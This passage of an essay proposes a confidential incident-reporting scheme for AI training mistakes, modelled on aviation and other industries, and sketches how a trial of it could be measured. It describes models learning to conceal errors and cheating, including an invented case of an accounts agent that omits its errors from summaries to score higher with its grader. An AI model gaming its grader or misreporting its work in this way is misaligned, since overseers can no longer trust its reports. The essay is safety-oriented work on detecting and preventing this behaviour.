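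Some grading errors seem to meet that condition. If training rewards a model for leaving mistakes out of its summaries, the model might also leave out a failed safety test or an action that broke its operator's limits. This connection is plausible but unproven, because it is uncertain how far such habits spread from routine work to dangerous situations.

A model that hides its faults could also make the number of reports misleading. Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors a month and staff notice 60. A change in training then teaches it to conceal errors, and staff notice only five of the next 100. Reports fall by more than 90% although the model is no more reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite closely related research, which found that a model can learn to hide cheating when developers put strong pressure on its chain of thought, for example by penalising it for reasoning about how to cheat.

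Models that conceal errors in their work are less of an obstacle to reporting training mistakes than to reporting misbehaviour. An engineer can find a rule that rewards concealment in the grader's code, even before any model has exploited it. This advantage would shrink if developers left models to write and check the graders.

The possibility of an irreversible failure is a harder objection to answer. The crash of TWA Flight 514 showed why the earlier United near miss mattered. If the first serious AI failure could not be undone, nobody would have a later chance to learn which of many small reports had pointed to it. Experts would have to identify the important reports in advance by reasoning about the causes of the reported problems, and they would sometimes choose wrongly. A reporting scheme could remove some causes of such a failure, but a low number of reports would not justify relaxing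 other safeguards.

### One workable scheme

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. A scheme for training mistakes could make these choices:

| Dimension | Options in the study | Choice for training mistakes |
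|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments | Staff and contractors report to an independent non-profit |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety, with private warnings about security |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | All four |
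| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with an anonymous first contact |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published alerts, without audits or penalties |

The level of risk matters most for the faulty grader. In this classification, a hazard is a dangerous condition in a system, and a situation arises when that condition meets the outside world. A faulty grader is a hazard even if no model has exploited it, so an engineer could already report it. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for reports of harm that becomes apparent only after release. Their system would complement this one, because engineers will miss many mistakes.

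Reporting systems in the nine industries seldom manage to pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Mandatory incident laws should therefore continue separately from the confidential scheme. The scheme should publish examples of what it wants reported, because vague definitions let companies avoid reporting, as car manufacturers did when they denied that known problems were related to safety. It should also keep the form short, since in cybersecurity 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

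The scheme should specifically invite contractors to report. According to Wei and Heim, air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports in a study of collisions between wildlife and airliners, and added information to another 7%. A contractor who builds training environments for several AI developers might likewise see a mistake that none of them has recognised.

Aviation's reporting scheme had support partly because the FAA involved pilots and airlines early in its design. AI engineers should have the same chance to change the rules before anyone asks them for a report. Wei and Heim caution that the aviation model may not suit AI, and they did not calculate whether the benefits would justify the cost. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not by itself enable learning, so the scheme would need enough experts to analyse them.

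### An invented report on concealed errors

Suppose a large developer is training an agent to reconcile business accounts. After each task, the agent writes a summary of its work. The grader awards up to ten points based on automatic checks of the accounts. A second model then reads the summary and deducts a point for every error the agent admits. The team added the deduction to discourage careless work.

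Two attempts by an AI agent each pass nine checks and contain three errors that the checks do not cover. One attempt loses a point for each error because its summary reports them, so it scores 6. The other attempt scores 9 because its summary omits them. The average score therefore rises as the agent learns to leave errors out of its summaries.

An engineer becomes suspicious and compares 200 logs from early and late in training. The agent makes about as many errors as before, but the share it admits has fallen from 70% to 15%. Her team removes the deduction and retrains the agent before release. A week later she sends an account of the mistake to the receiving body, whose rules her employer has accepted.

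A member of staff calls her on her private number, checks that she understands the system she describes, and asks whether customers have used the faulty version. If customers were still using it, he would refer her to the company's safety office and, if necessary, a public authority, because an anonymised alert could not get the agent withdrawn. He also asks who else knew about the bug, and she counts 14 people, including herself.

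Staff then edit the account:

| Detail in the original | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the company, agent and grader | Remove | They identify the company |
| The agent reconciles accounts | Remove | Few developers may sell such an agent |
| A contractor built the environment | Remove | The contractor's other clients may recognise it |
| Dates and length of the training run | Remove | Colleagues could match them to a particular run |
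| 200 logs, and a fall from 70% to 15% | Replace with a general description | Colleagues know who made the comparison |
| The grader read only the summary | Keep | It explains how errors stayed hidden |
| Each admitted error cost points | Keep | It explains why the agent hid them |

Three experts receive the edited version. One suggests a heavier penalty for hidden errors. If an admitted error costs *D* points, a hidden error costs *H* when the grader finds it, and the grader finds a share *q* of hidden errors, honesty scores better on average only if

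*q* × *H* > *D*

If the penalty were one point for an admitted error and three for a hidden one, the grader would have to find more than a third of the hidden errors to make admitting them the better choice for the agent. The experts prefer to remove the penalty for admissions, because heavy penalties for concealment might teach the agent to hide errors better. They also recommend widening the automatic checks, because the agent would lose nothing for errors that the checks miss.

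After a lawyer and the reporter have approved the text, the receiving body publishes this alert:

> *Graders that penalize honest summaries*
>
> During training, a model learned to leave its errors out of its summaries. The grader received only the summary and deducted points for each error reported there. Scores rose, although the model made about as many errors as before. Developers can check for this fault by taking a completed task with known errors, writing one summary that reports them and another that omits them, and running both through the grader. If the second scores higher, they should correct the grader and retest any model already trained with it. They should also keep some tasks with planted errors for testing only.

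An engineer at another company could run this test without knowing anything about the accounts agent. Outsiders would be unlikely to identify the developer, because many organisations train models that write summaries. But the reporter's managers would probably recognise the bug and know that any of 14 people might have reported it. She would have to either rely on the company's promise not to look for her or ask the receiving body to wait for a similar report.

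### What a trial would have to measure

The weakest parts of the case for a confidential scheme are the assumptions that it could hide reporters' identities from their own employers, that fear is the main reason people stay silent, and that minor mistakes warn of catastrophes. A year-long trial with several large developers and a wider group of smaller organisations could test the first two directly.

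The receiving body could test confidentiality by asking former employees of the developers, bound to secrecy, to guess which organisation each alert came from. With eight equally likely organisations, random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. If the guessers were right 40% of the time, the alerts would need more editing to hide their source. The guessers could also estimate how many people inside the organisation might have sent the report. Six and twelve months after each report, the body should ask the reporter whether anyone had questioned or punished them.

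An anonymous survey of all eligible staff, including those who had never contacted the scheme, could show how many had found a mistake worth sharing, how many had reported it, and why some had not. If most people who had not reported a mistake they found cited their contracts or loyalty to the company, better confidentiality would not bring in many more reports.

Report totals can't be compared fairly between companies without a denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends separating how harmful an AI system is from how widely people use it. The equivalent for training mistakes would be to count reports per hundred eligible staff or per training run. Twenty reports from a company with 2,000 eligible staff would be one per hundred, while ten from a company with 200 would be five per hundred. The higher rate might mean more mistakes or more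 openness, so the trial would also need independent engineers to inspect a random sample of graders at both companies.

The most useful measure of the scheme would be how many faults its alerts helped other developers find. Each participating organisation could run the test described in an alert and report, in confidence, whether it found the same mistake and whether it had already known about it. If 20 alerts led nobody to a new fault, the lessons would be either too familiar or too vague.

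A year would be too short to show whether the scheme had prevented a catastrophe. But investigators could trace the next ten serious control incidents to their causes and check whether earlier reports to the scheme had described the same causes. If none had, there would be little reason to think the reports could help anyone foresee a worse incident.
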